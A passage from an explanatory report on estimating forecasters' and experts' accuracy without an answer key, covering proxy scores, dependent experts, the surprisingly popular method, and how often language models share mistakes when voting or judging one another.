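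*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports about 600 forecasting experiments, in which the crowd was more accurate than most of its members in 73% of short-range forecasts, 71% of medium-range ones and 66% of long-range ones. In the rest, at least half of the members did as well as the crowd or better. This harms proxy scores less than these figures suggest, because different people may beat the crowd each time, and a ranking based on many questions only requires the crowd's errors to cancel out. But the decline at longer ranges is a reason for caution on questions about events ten years away.

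The yardstick can also come from outside the pool. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, a psychological study, scored forecasts of sports matches by their distance from the probabilities implied by betting odds, since nobody can observe a match's true probability. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest using the forecasts of superforecasters. The foundation would do well to look for an outside yardstick, because it has only five forecasters and one careless one can move their average a long way.

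### Can one forecaster replace a crowd?

In most tournaments, people forecast different questions at different times, and someone who forecasts later has more information. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, avoided this by having everyone forecast the same events at the same times. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, in five waves about three weeks apart. The study's preliminary slides, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, list questions such as who would win the 2020 US presidential election and what a bitcoin would cost the day after the election.

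Over all waves, forecasters' average proxy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their average Brier scores. A variant called the expected Brier score gave the same result. It takes the Brier score that a forecast would get under each possible outcome and weights it by the crowd's probability for that outcome. If a student gives herself a 15% chance of finishing her dissertation this year and the crowd says 25%, her expected Brier score is

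0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.1975

Her proxy score is 0.01. The difference between the two, 0.1875, is c(1 − c), which depends only on the crowd. The two scores therefore rank people in the same order when everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions and is compared with the same crowd.

The researchers split the 11 events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways to test whether closeness to the crowd on one group predicts accuracy on the other. The average correlation was 0.44 for the proxy score and 0.43 for the variant. Much of the drop from 0.66 is unavoidable, because five or six events are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. According to the slides, real Brier scores from the first group predicted accuracy on the second only slightly better. Eleven events are a small sample, and most resolved around the same election, so one surprise could have affected several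 results.

The researchers also asked whether proxy scores could find a single person to consult in place of a crowd. According to the slides, they ranked everyone after each wave by their scores so far and compared the top person's later forecasts with the averages of randomly chosen groups. The selected forecaster did far better than most individuals and about as well as much larger groups. The same person came first after every wave, which might have been luck, so the researchers also drew people at random from the top 50. These people also did better than people drawn from the whole sample, with the largest gains for single forecasters and small groups. The published paper likewise concludes that a few people, or even one, can approximate the accuracy of a much larger crowd.

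Part of this result follows from geometry. Suppose the crowd's average Brier score is 0.16, so its typical distance from the outcomes is the square root, 0.4. A forecaster with an average proxy score of 0.01 has a typical distance of 0.1 from the crowd. Her own distance from the outcomes must then be between 0.3 and 0.5, which puts her Brier score between 0.09 and 0.25. This holds on any set of questions, whether or not anyone's mistakes are independent. The closer a forecaster stays to the crowd, the less her accuracy can differ from the crowd's in either direction.

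Selecting people by proxy score therefore produces good substitutes for the crowd, but it did not make the crowd more accurate in this study. According to the slides, the benefit comes from avoiding people who make large errors. The scores were also somewhat better at separating poor forecasters from average ones than at separating good ones from each other. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that such measures may overlook accurate forecasters with unusual views. If the foundation's best forecaster is the only one who has noticed that a technology is about to fail, her disagreement with the others will lower her proxy score.

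One way to reduce this problem is to ask for metapredictions, which are predictions of what other people will forecast. The forecaster with the unusual view can then state it and separately show that she knows what everyone else thinks. Himmelstein and colleagues found that metapredictions could also be used to measure skill. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked participants to predict the forecasts of both the average participant and superforecasters. People who were good at this also tended to make accurate forecasts themselves.

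### Proxy scores compared with other signs of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein used their Good Judgment Project data to compare past accuracy with many other indicators of skill. They calculated each measure on a random half of a person's questions and correlated it with accuracy on the same half and on the other half. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation.

| Measure | What went with better accuracy | Same questions | Other questions |
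|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Smaller errors | – | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | Closer to the crowd | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | Closer to the crowd | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Size of updates | Smaller changes | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Frequency of updates | More changes | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Extremity of first forecasts | Further from one half | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Some measures don't depend on the choice of questions. Tests of political knowledge and of open-minded thinking each correlated at 0.10 with accuracy, well below the 0.27 for intelligence tests. Unexpectedly, forecasters who described themselves as more conscientious did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.13.

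The crowd forecast used to calculate the proxy scores had not been tuned for the purpose, so a better one might make the scores more predictive. Past accuracy was still clearly the better predictor, and unlimited data would not close the gap. Proxy scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.81 with each other, and the correlation for accuracy was 0.74. The standard correction for limited data divides the 0.60 correlation between proxy scores and accuracy by the square root of 0.81 × 0.74, which gives a little under 0.8, whereas an unlimited record of past accuracy would predict long-run accuracy perfectly.

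However, 0.74 is an optimistic figure for a track record, because both halves came from the same period. From one season to the next, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy rankings was only about 0.4. Records from several years ago may therefore be less useful to a foundation than forecasters' closeness to the crowd today, though this comparison didn't test how well proxy scores hold up from season to season.

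Good forecasters updated their forecasts often and by small amounts. The size of a person's updates correlated strongly with the proxy score (0.66), but their frequency hardly did (0.10). Frequency therefore adds information that the proxy score lacks, and a tournament organiser can count updates without knowing the outcomes.

To choose which measures to combine, the researchers fitted a regression that drops any predictor that contributes too little. Without outcome data, it gave the most weight to the proxy score of a person's first forecasts, then to extremity, with smaller weights for updating and intelligence. It dropped knowledge, open-mindedness, education and self-rated expertise. Extremity ranked second despite its low correlation because, among people equally close to the crowd, the bolder ones were more accurate, as we would expect if the crowd was still too cautious. This crowd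 forecast used an α of 1.5, and Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that stronger extremizing would have made extremity less useful as a measure.

Proxy scores on the current questions kept a large weight when past accuracy on other questions was added. The two complement each other because past accuracy shows how good a forecaster usually is, while proxy scores show how plausible her current forecasts are. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect intersubjective measures to be the most useful kind for a public tournament with questions up to a hundred years ahead. They expect accuracy records to soon become more useful in a company whose questions resolve within weeks.

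### Testing people before they forecast

A proxy score requires a crowd that has already answered the same questions. An organiser choosing among applicants has no such data, so tests of ability are more useful at this stage. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that psychological measures predicted performance when track records were short, but past performance became the stronger predictor as results accumulated.

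*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint by Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, presents a one-hour test designed for this purpose. It combines real forecasting questions with reasoning tasks that measure skills such as paying attention to base rates (how common something is in general) and revising a probability when new evidence arrives. These skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence. The whole test explained 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, and two thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile.

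A good part of this success comes from the forecasting questions, which take time to resolve. A former Good Judgment Project participant puts the wait at a month or more in a newsletter post about an earlier version, *the forecasting proficiency test*. That version explained over 60% of the variance, or about 40% with the reasoning tasks alone. Even 40% corresponds to a correlation of 0.63, far above the 0.27 for intelligence tests in the Good Judgment Project. Some of the difference may arise because the project's regular forecasters probably varied less in ability than the general public, and a narrow range lowers correlations.

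This test also relies partly on agreement. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,194 people's forecasts on the test's questions about quantities, such as the yearly change in US food prices. The model estimates the error that everyone tends to share on each question, and how widely each person's forecasts scatter around that shared error. A forecaster gets the highest ability estimate by giving exactly the forecasts that the model expects, including the shared error, so she gains nothing by being right where the others are wrong. Lee and colleagues measured skill at putting lists in order in a very similar way. Setti and colleagues' ability estimates still predicted accuracy well on questions not used to calculate them.

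According to the newsletter, the earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, as Himmelstein and colleagues had found for proxy scores. An organiser can use either method to remove weak forecasters from a large pool, but should be less confident that the top-ranked forecaster is really the best.

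## What happens when experts share sources or mistakes?

Suppose three of the foundation's five forecasters take all their answers from one newsletter, which is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. The other two do their own research, are each right 90% of the time, and make mistakes independently. The mean competence of the five is 0.72, so the pool is right more often than wrong.

Any two newsletter readers always agree. A reader and an independent forecaster agree on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of questions, and the two independent forecasters agree with each other on 82%. Average pairwise agreement is therefore

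each reader: (1 + 1 + 0.58 + 0.58)/4 = 0.79

each independent forecaster: (0.58 + 0.58 + 0.58 + 0.82)/4 = 0.64

The three newsletter readers rank first, although they are the worst forecasters. Pseudo-competence widens their lead, scoring them 0.835 and the independent forecasters 0.58, because it compares each independent forecaster with a majority that always follows the newsletter. These are exact rates, so asking more questions would only make the foundation more confident in the wrong order. Adding people who do their own research would help, but the pool needs five of them before they rank above the three readers.

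### Why it matters who shares the mistakes

Experts whose mistakes overlap agree more often than independent experts of the same accuracy. Two newsletter readers, for example, agree on 100% of questions instead of the 52% expected if they were independent.

If every pair's agreement rose by the same amount, everyone's average would rise equally and the expected ranking would not change. In the example, each reader gains 48 points on two of four comparisons, or 24 points on average, and the independent forecasters gain nothing. The copying therefore moves the readers from nine points behind the independent forecasters to 15 points ahead.

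The readers can overtake the independent forecasters even if they copy the newsletter on only some questions. If they answer the rest independently, still with 60% accuracy, this happens once they copy it on more than 37.5% of the questions.

Dependence across the whole pool usually does less harm, but it still weakens the ranking because weak experts have more mistakes to share. For example, if mistakes are independent, Ana (0.9) agrees with Chloe (0.7) on 66% of questions, and Dev (0.6) agrees with Chloe on 54%. If Ana's and Dev's correctness each have a correlation of 0.3 with Chloe's, these figures rise to 74% and 67%, and Ana's lead over Dev shrinks from 12 points to 7.

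Kurvers and colleagues simulated this kind of dependence in pools of ten people. They picked one person at random as an opinion leader and arranged everyone else's right and wrong answers to match the leader's to varying degrees, from 0 (no matching) to 1 (as much as each person's accuracy allowed). They tried settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 with 10, 25 or 100 questions and many distributions of accuracy, repeating each combination 2,500 times.

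Agreement and accuracy had a positive rank correlation in nearly every case where the population's mean accuracy was above one half. The correlation was weaker when people depended more on the leader, and it could disappear when they depended on the leader completely and there were few questions.

Under complete dependence, someone who gets 80 of 100 questions right and someone who gets 60 right disagree on only 20 questions, the fewest possible. Agreement then measures how similar two people's scores are, so the person in the middle of the pool agrees most with the others, and the best and worst people both look like outliers. The ranking probably still tended to place better people higher because the simulated populations with a mean above one half had a longer tail of weak people than of strong ones, so the best people were closer to the middle than the worst.

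In these simulations, everyone depended on the same leader. Kurvers and colleagues warn that the link between agreement and accuracy can break down when dependence differs between subgroups, as it does in the newsletter example. They found no evidence of such differences in their data on doctors, forecasters and students, although people's decisions were moderately correlated in all four datasets.

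### Finding dependent experts without an answer key

The three-expert formula doesn't reveal copying, because nearly any three agreement rates can be explained by some set of three accuracies. For two newsletter readers and one independent forecaster, it gives accuracies of 100% for the readers and 58% for the independent forecaster, in effect treating the newsletter as the truth.

With four experts, we can check whether their mistakes are independent. If they are, doubling any two experts' agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their reliabilities, as before. So if we split the four experts into two pairs and multiply the two results, every split should give the product of all four reliabilities. With two readers and two independent forecasters, pairing the readers together and the forecasters together gives 1 × 0.64 = 0.64, but pairing each reader with a forecaster gives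 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.026. These results differ, so the experts' mistakes can't all be independent.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) uses this check to find groups of classifiers that share a source. In its model, each classifier follows one hidden source, and classifiers with the same source tend to make the same mistakes. The covariances then follow one rank-one pattern for pairs within a group and another for pairs from different groups. For each pair, the method adds up how badly the check fails over all choices of two other classifiers. It then groups the pairs with high scores and chooses the number of groups that best fits the two patterns.

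In a pool of three newsletter readers and five independent forecasters, a pair of readers scores 12.3, a reader paired with an independent forecaster scores 4.9, and a pair of independent forecasters scores 3.7, so the readers stand out. In the original pool of five, however, the two independent forecasters have the highest score. The method needs a varied pool in which no single group is too large. When Jaffe and colleagues simulated 20 classifiers with one dependent group, their method performed close to the best possible when the group had up to six members, but worse with larger groups.

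They also tested it on a public competition to find cancer mutations in DNA, using predictions from about a hundred programs on each of three datasets. The scores, computed from the predictions alone, closely matched the dependence the researchers measured using the correct answers.

| Way of combining all the programs | Balanced error on the three datasets |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 2.8%, 4.0%, 4.3% |
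| Estimated accuracies, assuming independence | 1.7%, 2.8%, 2.3% |
| True accuracies, assuming independence | 1.7%, 2.8%, 2.3% |
| Estimated accuracies and groups | 1.6%, 2.3%, 1.8% |

Knowing the programs' true accuracies made no difference here. The improvement came from taking the groups into account.

Once we know the groups, we can compare experts only with people outside their own group. The newsletter readers' agreement with outsiders is 58%. An independent forecaster's agreement with outsiders is 70% if we count the three readers as one colleague. If we apply the three-expert formula to one reader and the two independent forecasters, it again gives their correct competences of 60%, 90% and 90%.

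Jaffe and colleagues first estimate how faithfully each classifier follows its source, then treat the sources as experts and estimate how accurate those are. If mistakes are equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no, a reader who misreports the newsletter, whose reliability is 0.2, 5% of the time has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or an accuracy of 59%. To choose a panel of at most five programs, they took the best program from each group and kept the five best. On all three datasets, a simple vote of this panel had a lower error than a vote of the five programs that looked best under the assumption of independence.

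### What the answers cannot reveal

We can't tell which group is right just by finding that there are two. The newsletter pool's answers would look exactly the same if the newsletter were always right and the two "independent" forecasters were each right 58% of the time and shared many of their mistakes. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a single hidden source that everyone follows is mathematically indistinguishable from the truth.

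A decision maker can often tell which account is true by looking up one answer. On about a third of the questions, both independent forecasters disagree with the newsletter. The forecasters are right on 98% of those questions if the original story is true, and on none if the newsletter is always right. Asking the experts what they read also helps.

Comparing experts' answers cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. *Multi-Agent Screening* notes the same problem for agents that give numerical scores. Comparing scores reveals when one agent's scores are two points higher than another's on average, but not when every score is five points too high.

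Even when we know every expert's accuracy, their answers may not show how often they fail together. Imagine three experts who are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Any two of them agree on 60%, and all three agree on 40%. Both of these descriptions fit:

| Experts who are wrong | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% of questions | 40% |
| Exactly one | 60% | 30% |
| Exactly two | 0% | 30% |
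| All three | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 90% | 70% |

The tables of answers would be indistinguishable, since each expert is the odd one out on 20% of questions in both cases. In a related result, Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the accuracies of three or more language models and the correlations between pairs of them do not determine how often all of them are wrong at once, even though calculating those correlations already requires an answer key.

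### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models are a good test case because researchers can ask many models thousands of questions with known answers. The models also have obvious reasons to make similar mistakes, such as overlapping training data.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to count how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Rozza and colleagues made a similar comparison for their nine small models, separating pairs that share a lineage (descent from the same family of trained models) from pairs that don't.

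| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 on the HuggingFace leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 on the Helm leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 9 small models, pairs with the same lineage | 1,560 | 42% | 32% |
| 9 small models, pairs with different lineages | 1,560 | 44% | 32% |

Chance levels differ because the HuggingFace questions mostly have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

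Some wrong options are especially tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 fairly accurate models had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been nearly perfect.

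Language models also share errors outside multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme questions. The random scatter in repeated answers was almost uncorrelated between models. Asking many times therefore averages out the scatter, but not the models' shared errors.

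*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six questions on which four models all gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In two cases, the models were right but had phrased the answer differently from the key. The other four answers were real errors, and each came from a shared convention or habit. In one, all four models reported a reaction's energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram.

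Chen tested 67 current models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. With so few of these failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but if the models made mistakes independently, it would be practically impossible for all 67 to fail on the same problem. Shared failures inflate agreement only if the models also give the same wrong answer, which is less likely on open-ended problems than on questions with four options.

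### Does it help to choose models from different companies?

An obvious way to group models is by company or family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) treats members of a family as near-duplicate voters. If n voters' mistakes have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. A family of eight models with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore worth about 1.8 votes. Letting each family vote as a unit, as the paper proposes, prevents a large family from dominating.

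But family explains only a small part of the overlap. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found that mistakes had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. By the formula above, nine models, one from each family in that test, would count as only about two independent votes, and adding more families with the same correlation would hardly raise this number.

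Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Rozza and colleagues found no such effect, and neither did the study of rough estimates. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Those questions made up about 22% of the total, so the match adds about nine points to the two models' overall agreement compared with a typical pair. Grouping models by their answers, as Jaffe and colleagues do, is therefore safer than grouping them by company.

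### Do better models err more alike?

On both leaderboards, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, for architecture and size. Their estimates for Helm imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the increase is only about five percentage points.

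Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models with accuracies of 80% and 70% on four-option questions should agree on 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 70%, the measure is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of only its chosen answer.

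They applied the similarity measure to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers on two demanding tests. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of this trend. If good models were similar because they failed only on the hardest questions, where all models make the same mistake, similarity would be much higher on harder questions, but it was only slightly higher.

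Errors in the answer key could explain some of it. If the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer count as making the same mistake, and these cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes. In the study of rough estimates, an audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. That is reassuring, but the study used small models on a different task.

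The evidence therefore favours the view that better models' mistakes are more alike, at least on multiple-choice questions. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Chen's results show that newer models still share many mistakes, but they don't compare strong models with weak ones as those two studies did.

### Tests of ranking models by agreement

In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024), models judge each other in groups of three, and the method drops the one that the other two rate lowest. Suppose the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. The two better models must both be right on at least 70% of questions. The weakest can match either of them on at most 60%, plus the questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as that model. The weakest model will therefore be dropped if it shares wrong answers with each of the others on fewer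 than 10% of questions.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expected models to share few wrong answers when writing long texts, because a long text can be wrong in many ways. On multiple-choice questions, the guarantee can easily fail. For example, if two models are both wrong on 20% of the questions and give the same answer on 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 12% of all questions. The method can still work without the guarantee, and in Dhurandhar and colleagues' experiments it recovered rankings close to the true ones.

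Later tests also found that agreement ranks models well. Rozza and colleagues tried two methods from *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) for estimating accuracy on their nine models. The first fits accuracies to the models' pairwise agreement, and the second counts how often each model agrees with an initial combined answer. Both methods' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true accuracies. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, the first by an average of 14 percentage points and the second by 10. We would expect this if the methods count agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy.

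*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on symbols like those on an optician's chart. The models' agreement with the most common answer correlated with their accuracy at 0.998. One model agreed on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%, while another agreed on 44.2% and was correct on 43.0%. On one chart, where every symbol pointed right, the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so they could agree on the correct answer without having read the symbols.

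Agreement also works when models grade longer answers. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) had models write questions, answer them and judge each other's answers. Their method gives more weight to judges who agree with the panel and to questions that separate the models well. Its ranking of 13 models had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, and it gave no weight to judges that answered at random or always gave the same score. This weighting would not remove a bias that most judges share, because judges without the bias would agree less with the panel and lose weight.

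These good results are compatible with the shared mistakes. In the two tests that compared agreement with accuracy directly, the models differed greatly in skill, with accuracies from 24% to 75% among the nine small models and from 43% to 97% on the charts. At least among the small models, shared mistakes were about as common between families as within them. As in the opinion-leader simulations, evenly spread dependence inflated the estimates but left most of the ranking intact. When Rozza and colleagues added shared mistakes to their statistical model, the combined answers became slightly less accurate.

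Agreement is likely to be less useful for estimating skill when the models are nearly equal in skill and some are closely related. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate each judge's reliability together with the quality of the models it compares in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, and this improved agreement with human preferences. They warn that if a method treats all judges as equally reliable when they are not, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking.

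Shared mistakes pose the greatest risk when there is only one judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a model that is always right would score only 80%, while a weaker model gets credit for every wrong answer it shares with the judge. As a result, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones.

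Goel and colleagues found the same kind of favouritism when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against some known answers before trusting the scores.

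## What if most experts are wrong, or one answer is rare?

Even if most experts are right on most questions, most can be wrong on a few. For example, many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so someone who correctly says Canberra agrees with fewer people than someone who says Sydney.

Kurvers and colleagues call a question "kind" if the majority gets it right and "wicked" if the majority gets it wrong. People who agreed more with the others were also more accurate on kind questions, but the researchers found no such relationship on wicked ones. They conclude that their method finds people who do well overall, but not those who solve the difficult cases.

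### The expert who sees what others miss

Suppose Grace and nine colleagues answer 100 yes-or-no questions, 20 of which are misleading. Each of the ten is right on 80% of the ordinary questions. On the misleading ones, Grace is right 90% of the time and each colleague 20%. Within each kind of question, their mistakes are independent. Overall, Grace is right on 82% of the questions and each colleague on 68%.

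Grace agrees with a colleague on 68% of the ordinary questions, as everyone does, but on only 26% of the misleading ones. Her average pairwise agreement is therefore

0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.596

while each colleague's is 0.671. The most accurate person in the pool ranks last. To rank first, she would have to be right on more than 97.5% of the ordinary questions, so that her extra agreement there made up for what she loses on the misleading ones.

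Confidence doesn't help to find her. As mentioned earlier, Koriat found that taking the more confident answer from each pair of people backfires when most people are wrong. These are his results for judging which of two lines is longer or which of two shapes is larger:

| Whose answer | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The more confident person | 85.9% correct | 19.9% correct |
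| The better member of the pair | 82.5% correct | 26.6% correct |

On the misleading items, the more confident answer was right less often than even the worse member of the pair, who was right 25.2% of the time. The less confident answer was right most often, at 31.9%, but choosing it would help only if we already knew which items were misleading. Koriat suggests that people draw a few clues from a shared set and feel confident if the clues all point the same way. Most of what people know about Sydney, such as its size and fame, points to the wrong answer.

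### Asking what other people will answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also ask each person to predict what percentage of other people will give a particular answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the real share, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

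To show why this should work, Prelec and colleagues describe an idealised crowd. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would say yes. Since it isn't, only 67% do. Everyone knows these two percentages, but not which one applies. A yes voter thinks there is a 67% chance that she is right, so she predicts that

0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86%

of people will say yes. A no voter is 83% sure of being right and predicts 71%. The average prediction is 81%, well above the real 67%.

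Each prediction is an average of the two possible percentages, so it lies between them. The real percentage is always one of those two. In a large crowd like this one, the correct answer therefore gets more votes than people predict, even if it loses the vote.

Votes and confidence alone could not have revealed this. Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In their second idealised crowd, 67% say yes if that is true and 17% if it is false:

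| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical although the correct answers differ, so no method that uses only those rows can get both questions right.

The predictions also show which group of voters knows more. For a yes-or-no question, the formula that Prelec and colleagues derive for this reduces to

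(no votes / yes votes) × (yes votes predicted by no voters / no votes predicted by yes voters)

For Philadelphia, this is (33/67) × (71/14), or about 2.5. So people who voted no give the correct answer about 2.5 times as much probability as people who voted yes, which matches the 83% and 33% that the two groups give it. We can therefore identify the better-informed group from a single question, without the answer key.

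### Does the method work with real people?

Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The average predictions in the general-knowledge study contained little information about what people would answer, because 81% of them were between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% in the other studies.

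The foundation needs forecasts, which are harder. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict American football games, elections and basketball games:

| Events | Participants | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
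| 216 football games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All online participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.5% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly basketball fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better than the majority when the participants were knowledgeable, but the largest gain was 3.5 election races out of 110, which could easily be luck. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three studies. One likely reason for the weak results is that nobody knows who will win a game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. When no minority has the decisive fact, there is little to learn from participants' predictions of each other's answers.

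Questions with three or more possible answers cause another problem, because several answers can get more support than people expect. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example with three answers in which a wrong answer exceeds its expected support by the most. Prelec and colleagues have a more elaborate rule for such questions, which compares what each group of voters predicts about the others. It requires that the people who vote for an answer assign it a higher probability than anyone else does.

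### Estimating expertise from these predictions

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses the same idea to estimate how good each person is. For every question, the model estimates the correct answer, how plausible each answer seemed beforehand, and how people would have voted if the other answer had been correct. Votes alone can't show how people would have voted in that case, so the model infers it from people's predictions of each other's votes.

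The model also gives each person an expertise score I between 0 and 1. If someone with no special expertise has probability q of receiving the evidence that points to the correct answer, a person with expertise I has probability

q + I(1 − q)

On a misleading question with q = 0.4, someone with expertise 0.5 would receive the right evidence 70% of the time. This model could give Grace a high score, because siding with a well-informed minority counts in her favour.

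McCoy and Prelec applied the model to 220 people from the studies described above. Its expertise scores correlated at 0.79 with people's real accuracy, compared with 0.74 for a version of the cultural consensus model. When the researchers accounted for how often each person voted with the majority and how often each answered "true", the correlations were 0.85 and 0.74. The scores therefore contain information about skill that a count of agreements with the majority does not.

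The predictions are essential to this. When McCoy and Prelec removed them from the single-question version of the model, its answers were almost the same as the majority's. With them, that version made 27% fewer errors than majority voting.

Still, an improvement from 0.74 to 0.79 is modest for a method that doubles the number of questions people must answer. The model also assumes that everyone knows how others would vote in either case, which McCoy and Prelec acknowledge is not entirely true. The method needs a reasonably large pool too, because among the foundation's five forecasters, a single vote moves the result by 20 percentage points, so an answer can easily be surprisingly popular by chance. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (McCoy and Prelec, 2024) presents a later version that still doesn't favour the majority's answer.

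A simpler method, from Martinie, Wilkening and Howe's *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (2020), works with probabilities. It weights each forecaster by the distance between her own forecast and the average forecast she expects from the others. Someone who says 90% and expects the others to say 60% gets six times the weight of someone who says 60% and expects 55%. The idea is that people move away from the common view when they have private information.

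On 500 true-or-false science statements, this weighting combined with some extremizing gave a Brier score about 0.06 lower than an extremized simple average. But the weighting also favors anyone who knows their opinion is unusual, so it should work best in pools where people who knowingly disagree with the others usually have a good reason.

### An expert who always says no

Agreement can also mislead when one answer is rare, even if most experts are good at recognising it. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a tumour. Hugo, one of its five radiologists, always reports no tumour. Each of his four colleagues catches 90% of tumours and correctly finds no tumour in 85% of healthy patients, and their mistakes are conditionally independent.

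A colleague says no to 10% of the patients with tumours and 85% of the healthy ones, so Hugo agrees with her on

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 77.5%

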